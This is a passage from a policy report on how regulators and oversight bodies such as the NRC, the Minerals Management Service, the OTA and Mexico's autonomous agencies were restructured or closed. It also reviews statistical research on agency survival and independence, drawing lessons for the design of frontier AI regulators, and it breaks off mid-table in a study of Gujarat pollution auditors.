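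The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed in October 1974, split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members serve five-year terms and can be removed only for cause. No more than three can come from one party. The AEC's promotional work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration. According to the budget office's memo to Ford in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the research agency would have about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees, while the NRC would have $140 million and 1,900. The memo lists the AEC among the agencies that recommended approval. The promoters of nuclear power would keep about thirty times the regulators' budget, so they had little reason to fight the split.

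Separating regulation from promotion did not immediately change how the regulators thought. Four of the first five NRC commissioners had worked in or with the AEC, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026). After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. It recommended replacing the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the NRC's commission and gave its chairman more power.

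### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

In the early 1980s, the NRC and the Energy Department, which had absorbed the research agency, both survived efforts to dismantle them, according to the official history *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who controlled the NRC's appropriations, threatened deep cuts unless it became less burdensome. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) calls this period the agency's "near-death experience". The NRC changed how it inspected reactors in response to the threat, although its statute, seats and members stayed the same.

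Congress then began to change the NRC's mission. It set performance targets for the agency in a 2019 law, and in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 it directed the agency to facilitate the use of civilian nuclear technology while still protecting public health and safety. The 2024 act, which had support from both parties, restored part of the promotional role that the 1974 reform had taken away from the regulator.

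President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Executive Order 14300). In it, he complained that the country had authorised 133 since-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978 and only a fraction of that number since. These figures alone are a weak argument against the NRC, because utilities stopped ordering reactors after electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose in the 1970s. The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor of any type and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It also required the agency to cut staff and rewrite its rules.

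In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran until 2029. No president had dismissed a sitting NRC commissioner before. The commission then had three Democrats and two Republicans, so removing one Democrat and appointing one Republican was enough to change the majority. Commissioner Annie Caputo resigned at the end of July, leaving three members, the minimum for a quorum. Two new members joined in December, and in January 2026 Trump made one of them, Ho Nieh, chairman.

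The NRC also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025. Geiger reports that they included the general counsel and many of the most senior technical experts. No rule on seats or quorum could have prevented these departures, and they may affect safety reviews more than the change of chairman. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that interns and fellows would replace the most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

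The commission has since moved quickly, finishing a new licensing route for advanced reactors in March 2026, 21 months ahead of the legal deadline. According to a September letter to Nieh from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the whole overhaul comprised 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The senators supported efficient regulation but doubted that the NRC had assessed the combined effect of so many changes on safety. They were particularly concerned about a proposal to drop the requirement that operators keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

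Another change affects the expert committee that had questioned Fermi 1. The 1957 law caps the committee at 15 members but sets no minimum, which left the government free to shrink it. Trump's order directed the NRC to reduce it to the least that the statute requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes the resulting rule, which the NRC published in November 2026. The rule sets a minimum of seven members and ends the automatic referral of licence renewals to the committee. It also removes the committee's right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. It is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The NRC could still raise or lower the new minimum, because it comes from a regulation and not from Congress.

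Another rule blurs the separation that Congress made in 1974. Companies seeking a commercial licence may now reuse safety analysis and test data from demonstration projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional role. The NRC replied to critics that it will still evaluate every project independently and that repeating good tests would waste money. In practice, the review's independence depends on staff who can tell when the data are inadequate, and the agency has just lost many of them.

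It is unclear whether the NRC is now captured. Three of its five members have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. Nieh came from Southern Nuclear, which operates reactors, but he had also spent more than twenty years at the NRC, including time as a resident inspector. At an energy summit in June 2026, he defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that soaring demand for power requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Congress asked for faster licensing too, so speed alone does not prove capture. A better test is how often the commission overrules safety objections from its own staff, and the senators asked Nieh for the staff's formal dissents.

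### The break-up and reunion of the Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 by internal order, without a statute establishing it. The MMS leased the seabed to oil and gas companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs for safety. Stricter inspections could delay drilling, which would reduce that revenue.

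In 2008 the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported on one of the service's offices, near Denver, which accepted oil and gas from companies in place of cash royalties and sold it. Nineteen employees, about a third of the staff, had taken gifts from companies, and some had used drugs or had sexual relationships with industry contacts. He described "a culture of ethical failure". His second report, in May 2010, covered an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where inspectors had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sports events. One inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and found no violations.

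This is stronger evidence of capture than the AEC's conduct because it includes actions by the industry, but it has gaps. The 2008 report concerned sales, not safety. Inspectors in Lake Charles received most of the gifts before 2007, and the practice declined after that. Investigators there also examined an allegation that inspectors let company employees fill in inspection forms, but could not establish that anyone had falsified a form.

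In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. About a month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). A 1950 reorganisation plan allowed this because it lets the secretary rearrange the department. By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing and environmental review, another handled safety, and an office collected the revenue.

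In January 2011, a presidential commission on the spill recommended that Congress create an independent safety agency inside the department, led by an expert director with a fixed term long enough to span a change of president. The House had already passed a bill in July 2010 to replace the MMS by statute, but the Senate never voted on it. So the new safety bureau had no better legal protection than the agency it replaced.

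The evidence on whether the split worked is mixed. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced environmental rules. The absence of a comparable spill since the split is only weak evidence that it worked, because such disasters are rare. If one happened every 40 years on average, whatever the regulator did, there would be a 69 per cent chance of having none in any given 15 years.

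On 3 April 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would recombine leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, on 10 July. It keeps revenue collection separate to avoid a conflict of interest. Burgum argues that safety and leasing don't need the same separation, because reviews of the disaster mainly blamed operational failures by companies. He adds that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force and that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems.

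Burgum has a point about duplication, but his reading of the disaster is more doubtful, because a company's mistake and a regulator's failure to catch it can both contribute to an accident. The presidential commission blamed government oversight as well as the companies. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by an environmental campaign group, stresses the commission's finding that housing leasing and safety together created dangerous conflicts of interest. Under the order, the merged bureau is also expected to advance the administration's goal of "energy dominance", so its director will have to weigh safety against leasing in every budget. The separation was never complete, however, since both bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary even before the merger.

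Congress has not stopped the merger. In April, *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026) reported that some members seemed unfamiliar with the plan. A group of Democrats, whose votes the secretary did not need for the merger, later asked the GAO to investigate. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, they feared that the department was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety, and they questioned a proposed 20 per cent staff cut.

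### The office that Congress stopped paying for

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it independent advice on science and technology. The OTA studied subjects such as missile defence, energy and medical technology, and had no power over companies. It was governed by a board of twelve members of Congress, six from each chamber and six from each party, which appointed the director for a six-year term. Because the board was evenly split, neither party could order a convenient report without some support from the other.

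Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and had promised to shrink government, starting with Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives still resented its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Some Republicans defended it, and one of them, Congressman Amo Houghton of New York, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the Senate did not agree. The final budget included only enough money to close the office, which shut in September 1995.

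Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so its provisions for the board, the party balance and the director's term remain on the books even though the office no longer exists. Defunding the OTA was easy because an American agency needs a new appropriation every year. This requirement works like the expiry clause discussed earlier, even when the statute is permanent, because either chamber could end the OTA by refusing the money.

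Attempts to revive the OTA have failed, even though its statute survives and Congress would only have to vote the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) describes unsuccessful proposals to restore its funding in the Congress of 2003 and 2004. A 2019 attempt in the House also failed. The GAO took over part of the OTA's work. According to Sargent's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a dedicated office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

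That replacement has weakened the case for reviving the OTA. In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises governments, to study the scientific advice Congress receives. The academy did not evaluate reopening the OTA, because Congress had already built up the GAO's capacity. A government can therefore make a closure permanent by letting another organisation take over the work, without having to win a vote on repeal.

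A simpler explanation for the OTA's closure than industry pressure is that few people outside Congress depended on it. Voters would not notice its absence, and no business needed its permission for anything. Its reports sometimes annoyed particular industries, but it is hard to identify a company behind the closure.

### Mexico's constitutional regulators

Mexico had protected several regulators much more strongly. Constitutional reforms gave autonomy to the competition commission and the telecommunications institute in 2013, and in 2014 to the institute that enforced the right to government information. A president could not remove their commissioners at will, and an ordinary law could not abolish the regulators.

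President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who took office in 2018, portrayed such bodies as expensive duplicates that served private interests. Vacancies had weakened some of them before anyone amended the constitution. In April 2023 the transparency institute lost its quorum because it had four of its seven commissioners and needed five. It could not hold full sessions until August, when the Supreme Court allowed it to meet with four.

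On 5 February 2024 López Obrador sent the lower house a constitutional amendment in the name of "organic simplification", according to the Senado de la República (2024). Of the seven bodies it targeted, five had full constitutional autonomy and two, both energy regulators, had a weaker status inside the executive branch, as the Congreso de Jalisco explains. He lacked the votes at the time. An amendment needs two-thirds of the members present in each chamber of the federal congress and a majority of the 32 state and city legislatures.

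That changed with the election of June 2024, when López Obrador's party, Morena, and its allies won about 55 per cent of the vote for the lower house and 73 per cent of its seats. They fell just short of two-thirds in the Senate, but defectors from the opposition made up the difference. The lower house passed the amendment in November, and the Senate soon followed. According to *Publican en el DOF eliminación de 7 organismos autónomos* (2024), 21 of the 32 legislatures had approved it by 10 December, four more than necessary. A separate amendment in October had barred courts from reviewing constitutional amendments, so the regulators had no realistic chance of winning in court.

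President Claudia Sheinbaum published the amendment on 20 December. The *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2024) ends the commissioners' terms when the laws for the new system take effect and assigns any savings to a pension fund. It also removes the transparency institute's right to challenge laws before the Supreme Court. Energy regulation passes to the energy ministry. The government also owns Pemex, the oil company, and CFE, the dominant electricity company, so it now regulates an industry in which it has the largest stake. The AEC had a similar conflict of interest, although the reactors it promoted belonged to others.

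The competition and telecommunications regulators fared somewhat better. El Reportero de la Comunidad (2024) reported that legislators planned to merge them into an independent technical body to comply with Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada. The decree provides for the competition authority to have technical and operational independence, its own assets, and a separation between those who investigate a case and those who decide it. In July 2025 Congress created two new commissions instead of one merged body. The competition and telecommunications commissions each have five members, down from seven. Andrea Marván, who had led the old competition commission, became head of the new one.

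The transparency institute had no such outside support. Its work on access to federal records went to the government's anti-corruption ministry, which now reviews complaints about other ministries' secrecy. *Cambio constitucional, órganos garantes y acceso a la información* (Peña, 2025) describes the aim of the whole reform as eliminating autonomous bodies and transferring their functions to the executive. The possible savings from simplification do not justify letting an official who answers to the president decide which of the president's records the public may see.

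The Mexican case is a more severe test of entrenchment than the other three. The constitution protected the regulators throughout López Obrador's term, and the amendment was still pending when he left office in October 2024. The protection ended once one coalition could meet the threshold for amendment, as had happened with Hungary's court. Some electoral systems can give a party with 55 per cent of the vote two-thirds of the seats, so the strength of a supermajority rule depends partly on how votes turn into seats.

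### What separated the outcomes

The legal form mattered a good deal for what a government had to do:

| Body | Legal protection | What the government did | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1974 | Statute | Split it by a new statute | House, Senate and president |
| NRC, 2025–26 | Statute with for-cause protection | Dismissed a member, cut staff, rewrote rules | President, plus the Senate for new members |
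| MMS, 2010 and 2026 | None beyond a departmental order | Split it, then recombined its successors | Interior secretary |
| OTA, 1995 | Statute with a balanced board | Ended its funding | Either chamber could refuse the money |
| Mexico's regulators, 2024 | Constitution, for most of them | Amended the constitution | Two-thirds of both chambers and most state legislatures |

Legal form does not explain which bodies survived. The OTA had a statute and disappeared, while offshore safety inspection rested only on an order and has continued through every reorganisation. It is more useful to ask who would suffer if the body stopped working. A reactor needs an NRC licence to operate, so even a company that resents the NRC cannot want it to disappear. Oil companies likewise need somebody to issue leases. Nobody needed the OTA's approval for anything, and the journalists and citizens who relied on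 Mexico's transparency institute had little influence over the governing coalition.

Companies' dependence on a regulator's approval protects its existence more than its strictness, because they have good reason to lobby for a regulator that approves quickly. A frontier AI body that must approve models before release would probably gain the same protection and face the same pressure. One that only publishes evaluations would probably be easier to defund, as the OTA was, unless companies or governments come to rely on its findings.

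How a body was funded also made some difference, though less than the OTA's closure suggests. The NRC recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses, but Congress still has to approve its spending, which is why Domenici's threat worked. A fee that went straight to the regulator would remove that pressure, but the regulator's income would then depend on the size of the industry.

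An oversight body could also have allies abroad. Mexico's trade partners could invoke a treaty, and the two regulators it covered got successors with some independence. An international agreement on testing AI models could help a national body in the same way, if breaking the agreement had consequences the government cared about.

The size of the governing majority mattered most in Mexico and least in the offshore cases, where no vote took place. A broad coalition supported splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 because almost everyone gained something from it. A two-thirds threshold does not distinguish that kind of majority from Morena's in Mexico. Requiring some opposition members to agree would better distinguish them.

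### When restructuring is the remedy

If Congress had barred changes to the AEC's structure in 1954, the agency would have kept its dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, which reformers later wanted to end. A rule requiring a two-thirds vote might not have blocked the 1974 act, which passed by wide margins. The MMS is a harder case because, if its structure had been set by statute, Salazar would have needed the Senate's approval to change it, and the Senate never voted on the House bill, even in the year of the spill. The department's freedom to reorganise made a quick response possible, but it also let Burgum reverse that response. Congress also used abolition as a remedy in 2010, when it closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator, after the financial crisis.

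So a blanket ban on restructuring is a poor rule. A legislature could instead fix in law the principle that the structure serves, such as keeping promotion and safety in separate organisations with separate heads. That would have allowed the splits of 1974 and 2010 and blocked the offshore merger of 2026. The principle might be useful for AI too, since Lutnick made the American AI testing centre the industry's main contact in government while it was also testing the industry's models.

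A safety office separated from the people who fund or build the technology may know less about it, and small agencies lose experts to larger ones. In 1975 the NRC had 1,900 employees, enough to run its own research. An AI safety office with forty staff might do better inside a larger scientific agency. Its statute would then have to protect its director and budget from the host agency and let it publish findings without the host's approval.

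The statute can also specify what happens to the members and their work if a later government reorganises the body. Members could serve out their terms in the successor body, which is roughly what EU judges demanded in the Hungarian and Spanish reorganisations. The old body could keep its powers until the successor has the staff and rules to use them. Mexico's decree has a version of this second safeguard, keeping earlier decisions valid and transferring employees to the offices that took over. Such terms allow structural reform but remove one bad-faith reason for it, which is to get rid of particular officials.

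### How little four cases can prove

The cases differ in almost every respect. Even if only four yes-or-no features mattered to a body's fate (whether it has secure funding, whether powerful groups need it, whether its rules are entrenched, and whether one party dominates the government), they could combine in 16 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those. The OTA may have closed while the NRC survived because companies need NRC licences, because the NRC collects fees, or because a newly elected majority wanted to show it could cut Congress's own budget. The two histories provide no way to tell these explanations apart.

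As with the packed boards, this comparison leaves out the bodies that nobody tried to split or close. The influence of companies is also hard to trace, because they may benefit from a reorganisation they did nothing to cause. The inspector general documented gifts to MMS staff, but there is no comparable evidence that an oil company asked for the merger of 2026 or that a reactor builder asked for Hanson's dismissal.

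Even the outcomes are open to dispute. A researcher who counts surviving agencies would record the NRC as a success, since it still has five commissioners and its 1974 statute, but one who compares its staff, mission and rules with those of 2018 might record it as restructured. Mexico's new competition commission began work only in October 2025, so it is too early to tell whether it will rule against a state-owned company.

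## Statistics on agency survival and actual independence

Researchers who compare hundreds of agencies can test explanations that they could not tell apart using only four cases, and they can include agencies that nobody attacked. But they need something they can count, and most have used how long an agency lasts or how long its head keeps the job. Neither directly measures whether the agency serves the public purpose set out in its law.

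### How often American agencies close

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman came close to answering yes. He compared the organisations inside American executive departments in 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of those on the 1923 list, about 15 per cent, had disappeared. Kuipers, a scholar of public administration, traces later research on the survival of public organisations to this book.

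Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He listed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of 1997. He gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent.

The gap is even wider in yearly terms. Kaufman's figure works out at about one closure a year for every 300 organisations, and Lewis's at one for every 26. If those rates stayed constant, 85 per cent of Kaufman's organisations would survive fifty years, but only 14 per cent of Lewis's agencies would.

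Part of the difference comes from Kaufman's sample. He compared lists from 1923 and 1973, so he missed agencies that were both created and closed between those years. His 1923 list also favoured organisations that had already lasted for some time, because those that failed early were already gone. And he left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be more fragile. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, which avoids the first two problems, though we can learn little from his results about agencies created before 1946.

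The two men also counted different events. Lewis used a federal directory's list of abolished agencies. He ignored simple renamings and transfers, but counted an agency as closed if its name, location and functions had all changed, even when staff and some of the work continued elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining duties. The 59 per cent therefore measures how often agencies lose their separate identity, and the government gives up the work itself much less often.

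Lewis analysed these closures with a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. Suppose a government sets up 100 boards and closes 2 in the first year, 7 in the second and 3 in the third. The hazard rate is 2 per cent in the first year, 7.1 per cent in the second (7 of the remaining 98) and 3.3 per cent in the third (3 of 91). This method can also use data from agencies still open when the study ends. A board that opened in 1990 and was still running at the end of the study in 1997 counts as seven years without a closure.

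In Lewis's model, each circumstance multiplies an agency's yearly risk by a fixed amount. His estimates imply these multipliers:

| Circumstance | Yearly risk of closure multiplied by |
|---|---|
| A statute created the agency, not an executive decision | 0.5 |
| The House has a different majority party than when the agency began | 1.3 (may be chance) |
| The president comes from a different party than when the agency began | 1.7 |
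| One party holds both Congress and the presidency | 2.0 |
| The country is at war | 2.6 |
| The agency was meant to be temporary | 3.7 |

The risk of termination rises most, more than tripling, when one party's full control of government gives way to the other's. This supports Moe's view that groups in power should fear the next election, and it supports writing an AI body into law. If an agency without a statute has a yearly risk of 4 per cent, it has about a 66 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Halving the risk raises that to 82 per cent. But Congress may give statutes mainly to agencies it already values, in which case the statute itself would explain only part of the difference in survival.

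### The age at which the risk peaks

The economist Anthony Downs wrote in the 1960s that agencies become safer as they age because they gather supporters. Theories of deliberate design instead suggest that an agency should be safest while the coalition that created it is still in power, and more exposed as that coalition breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, predicted that an agency's risk of being closed would first rise and then fall. In their model, politicians don't know whether a new agency will disobey them or do its work badly. They learn this from rare events, such as scandals or accidents, each of which harms them. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so they wait until the harm clearly outweighs the cost of closing it. The worst agencies reach this point after some years, and the risk then falls because most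 of the remaining agencies are sound.

They tested this on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones, and a risk that rises and then falls fitted best. The age at which it peaks is much less certain, given as five years in their abstract and twelve in their conclusion. In their most flexible model, which estimates the risk separately for each of the first twenty years, the second, fifth, twelfth and nineteenth years look about equally dangerous, and the difference between the first year and the fifth is significant only at the 10 per cent level. It would therefore be unwise to plan an AI body's protections around a particular year of danger.

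Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the government was running a large deficit. They attribute this to the short-term costs of closure, such as severance pay and moving the work elsewhere. A government short of money can still cut an agency's budget until the agency is useless, but they do not count this as a closure. They argue that such cases are rare and often end in formal closure. Leaving them out is a serious omission for an AI testing body, which depends on a small number of experts.

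Their definition of closure has a similar effect, because an agency closes only if its name, functions, personnel and organisation all change. The American AI testing centre would probably count as surviving both its renamings, even though the commerce secretary gave it a new purpose the first time.

### Whether insulated agencies last longer

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) returned to his data to ask whether agencies that Congress had shielded from the president lasted longer than others. He looked at five kinds of protection. Congress can create an agency by statute, exclude it from the president's power to reorganise departments, let it bypass the normal review by the president's budget office, give its leaders fixed terms, or limit how many of them may come from one party.

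Lewis found that insulated agencies had a significantly longer expected life. He thinks this is partly because they are harder to close and partly because Congress has less reason to close them, since an agency that presidents cannot easily steer should stay closer to what the middle member of Congress wants. Fixed terms and party limits do little to make closure harder, so if agencies with those rules still last longer after allowing for the other protections, that supports the second explanation. However, Lewis had no measure of what agencies decided, so he had to assume that insulated ones stayed closer to Congress.

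All the agencies in his sample also began before *Slaughter*, so a fixed term may do much less for a new AI commission than it did for a commission in 1960.

Most statistical work on agency closure uses American data, as Greasley and Hanretty (2016) note. They study British agencies, which a parliamentary majority can usually close by itself. They also distinguish closing an agency from ending its policy, since a ministry may continue the agency's work.

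Separate data cover British executive agencies, which carry out government work at arm's length from ministers, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers were more likely to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Missing performance targets did not make an agency more likely to be closed, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that relied less on government budget funding were somewhat less likely to be closed. This suggests that good work alone will not protect an AI body in Britain from a new minister who wants to be seen making changes.

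### Whether legal protection keeps officials in office

An agency can survive while a government replaces everyone who runs it, so other researchers count changes of leadership, a method that comes from work on central banks. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the laws of central banks in up to 72 countries and recorded how often each bank changed its governor. Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation. Where governments ignored the law, turnover was a better guide to independence than the legal text.

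Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) found that high inflation makes central bankers more likely to be replaced, so rapid turnover can result from bad outcomes as well as cause them. Similarly, if a government dismissed the head of an AI testing body after the body failed to catch a dangerous model, the dismissal might show accountability rather than interference.

Hanretty and Koop, in *Shall the law set them free?*, applied the method to 87 regulators in 17 western European countries, using the careers of 321 chief executives. They combined two measures, turnover and vulnerability. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years a head stays, so an average of five years gives a score of 0.2. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government followed by a change of head within six months. The Greek financial markets regulator scored 0.2 on vulnerability because its head changed after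 only one of five changes of government, but that time, in 2004, the new government replaced the entire board.

They compared these measures with a score for formal independence, built from 22 questions about each regulator's legal position. The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was almost zero, at 0.03. A positive relationship appeared only after they allowed for the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who must agree before a government can act. A regulator that moved up by one standard deviation in formal independence (a typical gap between regulators) would then gain about a quarter of a standard deviation in actual independence. A comparable improvement in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and Britain, had by far the largest effect.

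Hanretty and Koop illustrate the size of these effects with the Greek regulator. To become as independent as its German counterpart, it would need the third-highest formal independence in the sample, and Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway. A legislature can rewrite a regulator's statute in one session but cannot improve the rule of law that quickly, so the smaller effect of formal independence is still useful, if it is real.

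Hanretty and Koop's result for formal independence weakened when they counted changes of head within nine or twelve months of a new government, instead of six. It then fell just short of statistical significance even at the lenient 10 per cent level. Low turnover is also an ambiguous sign of independence, because a government has no reason to dismiss a head who does what it wants. They checked for this among the 26 heads who had served for at least twelve years. Eighteen had led regulators where no change of government had been followed by a new head, and the careers of the other eight did not suggest obedience. This is reassuring about very long tenures, but less so about an obliging head who stays for eight years.

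The measure would also work badly for American commissions. At the FTC in 2025, it would count the chair's customary resignation as a sign of vulnerability but miss the dismissal of commissioners Slaughter and Bedoya, because neither was the chair.

The formal score also covers only some legal rules. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop used data from 175 regulators worldwide to test whether the usual questions measure the same thing, and found that some did not. They therefore dropped the questions about who appoints the head and the board from the European study. Most of the remaining questions concern terms, dismissal, other jobs, money and staff. None covers a board's size, its quorum or how many members may come from one party. The European study therefore supports legal protection in general, but does not show whether a legislature should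 fix the size of an AI board.

Hanretty and Koop's measure also covers only independence from politicians. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a review of this research, argues that statutes only partly determine how agencies behave, because their dealings with other people and organisations also matter. For a frontier AI regulator, those organisations would include the developers. Martino Maggetti, whom Hanretty and Koop cite, has suggested that a regulator with little dependence on politicians may depend more on the companies it regulates. If so, an AI regulator could score well on their measure while being captured by a developer.

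### Whether party limits produce different views

The earlier cases showed how presidents got round party limits. *Partisan Balance with Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) examines whether this is typical. It uses campaign donations to estimate the political views of several hundred appointees to more than twenty federal agencies over six presidencies.

They found that party limits make a difference and that the difference has grown. A president who has used up his own party's seats must choose from outside it. When Reagan filled seats on the civil rights commission in the early 1980s, he could choose from many conservative Democrats. As the parties sorted themselves by ideology, such candidates became rarer, and members from the other party came to hold more distant views. A party limit may therefore give an AI commission a wider range of views today than Reagan's example suggests.

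Donations reflect general political views, however, and a Democrat and a Republican with very different donation records might still agree about testing frontier models, especially if both had worked for developers. A study of appointments would also make the party limit look effective even if a president later dismissed the minority members.

### Why these correlations can mislead

None of the agencies in these studies received legal protection at random, so whatever led lawmakers to grant it may also explain what happened to the agencies later.

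Legal protection can appear to reduce early dismissals even if it has no effect, because governments that respect regulators may be more likely to adopt it. In a hypothetical group of 20 countries, ten have governments that respect regulators, and 10 per cent of agency heads there lose their jobs early. In the other ten, governments do not respect regulators, and 50 per cent of heads lose their jobs early. If eight of the first ten countries and two of the second ten write protection into law, the early dismissal rate is 18 per cent in countries with the protection and 42 per cent in those without it.

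The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If only two of the respectful countries adopt legal protection, and eight of the others adopt it to reassure investors, the two rates swap and the law appears to cause dismissals. In Hanretty and Koop's data, formal independence had almost no correlation with actual independence before the adjustments and a positive correlation after them. This implies that, overall, regulators with more formal protection were in less favourable political conditions. The usual worry, that countries which respect independence also write it into law, may therefore be the wrong one for western Europe.

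*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) examines two reasons why European governments might make regulators independent. They may want to make their promises more credible, or they may fear that a rival coalition will replace them and change their policies. Both reasons could produce strong laws in places where regulators are at risk. In the United States, the leading legal articles hold that Congress is more likely to create independent agencies when another party holds the presidency, according to The Regulatory Review's *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies*. Such an agency may start with determined opponents in the White House and equally committed supporters in Congress. If it lasts, that support may explain its survival as much as its statute does.

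Statistical controls account only for differences that researchers can measure. Lewis could control for which party held the House, but not for how strongly particular members of Congress cared about a given agency. Following the same agency before and after a change in its protection would be more convincing. Hanretty and Koop could not do this, because they averaged each regulator's record over many years.

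*Slaughter* could give American researchers a better test, because it affected many commissions at once, regardless of their individual records. The SEC, whose statute never protected its members from removal, could serve as a comparison. If removal protection mattered, decisions at the commissions that lost it should change more after June 2026 than decisions at the SEC. The comparison would be imperfect, because the dismissals began in early 2025 and other members may have become cautious well before the ruling. The same events may also have weakened the convention that shielded the SEC.

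### Why the longest-lived agency may be a captured one

Even a perfect study of agency survival would not measure independence, the outcome that matters most here. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the FTC and the Commission on Civil Rights have all survived by Lewis's definition, although presidents dismissed members of each and the NRC also lost hundreds of staff.

Closure is not always a failure. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it abolished four smaller narcotics agencies, and people who wanted stricter enforcement got it. Lewis counts all four as closures because he had no reliable way to separate hostile closures from friendly ones. The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission raises the same problem.

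A captured agency may also be unusually secure. Carpenter and Lewis trace the old belief that agencies are long-lived to Herbert Simon and others, who thought agencies survive by building close ties with the groups they serve. For a regulator, the best-organised of those groups is often the industry it regulates. Suppose lenient AI bodies each have a 2 per cent chance of being closed each year, because developers defend them in Congress, and strict ones have a 5 per cent chance. After twenty years, about 67 per cent of the lenient bodies would still exist, but only 36 per cent of the strict ones. A researcher who treated survival as success would recommend the lenient design.

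## Studies of influence by regulated companies

Researchers can test for capture by comparing an overseer's report on a company with an independent measurement, or with another overseer's view of the same company. This is a better test than whether the agency survives. A few studies have done this, mostly for factories, banks and patents. The evidence on AI companies is newer and much weaker.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

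Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to file a yearly report by a private auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Critics of the IVOs in California law and the proposed FRONTIER Act worry about the same arrangement. The state's High Court had ordered the scheme and added safeguards. An audit team needed four members with degrees in specified subjects, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

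Even so, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors often charged less for a report than the required sampling would have cost, which suggests that some never took the samples.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to new rules for two years.

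| | Ordinary rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance (an average in the second year) |
| Re-checks | None until late in the second year, and only for research | 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
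| Bonus for accuracy | None | Second year only |

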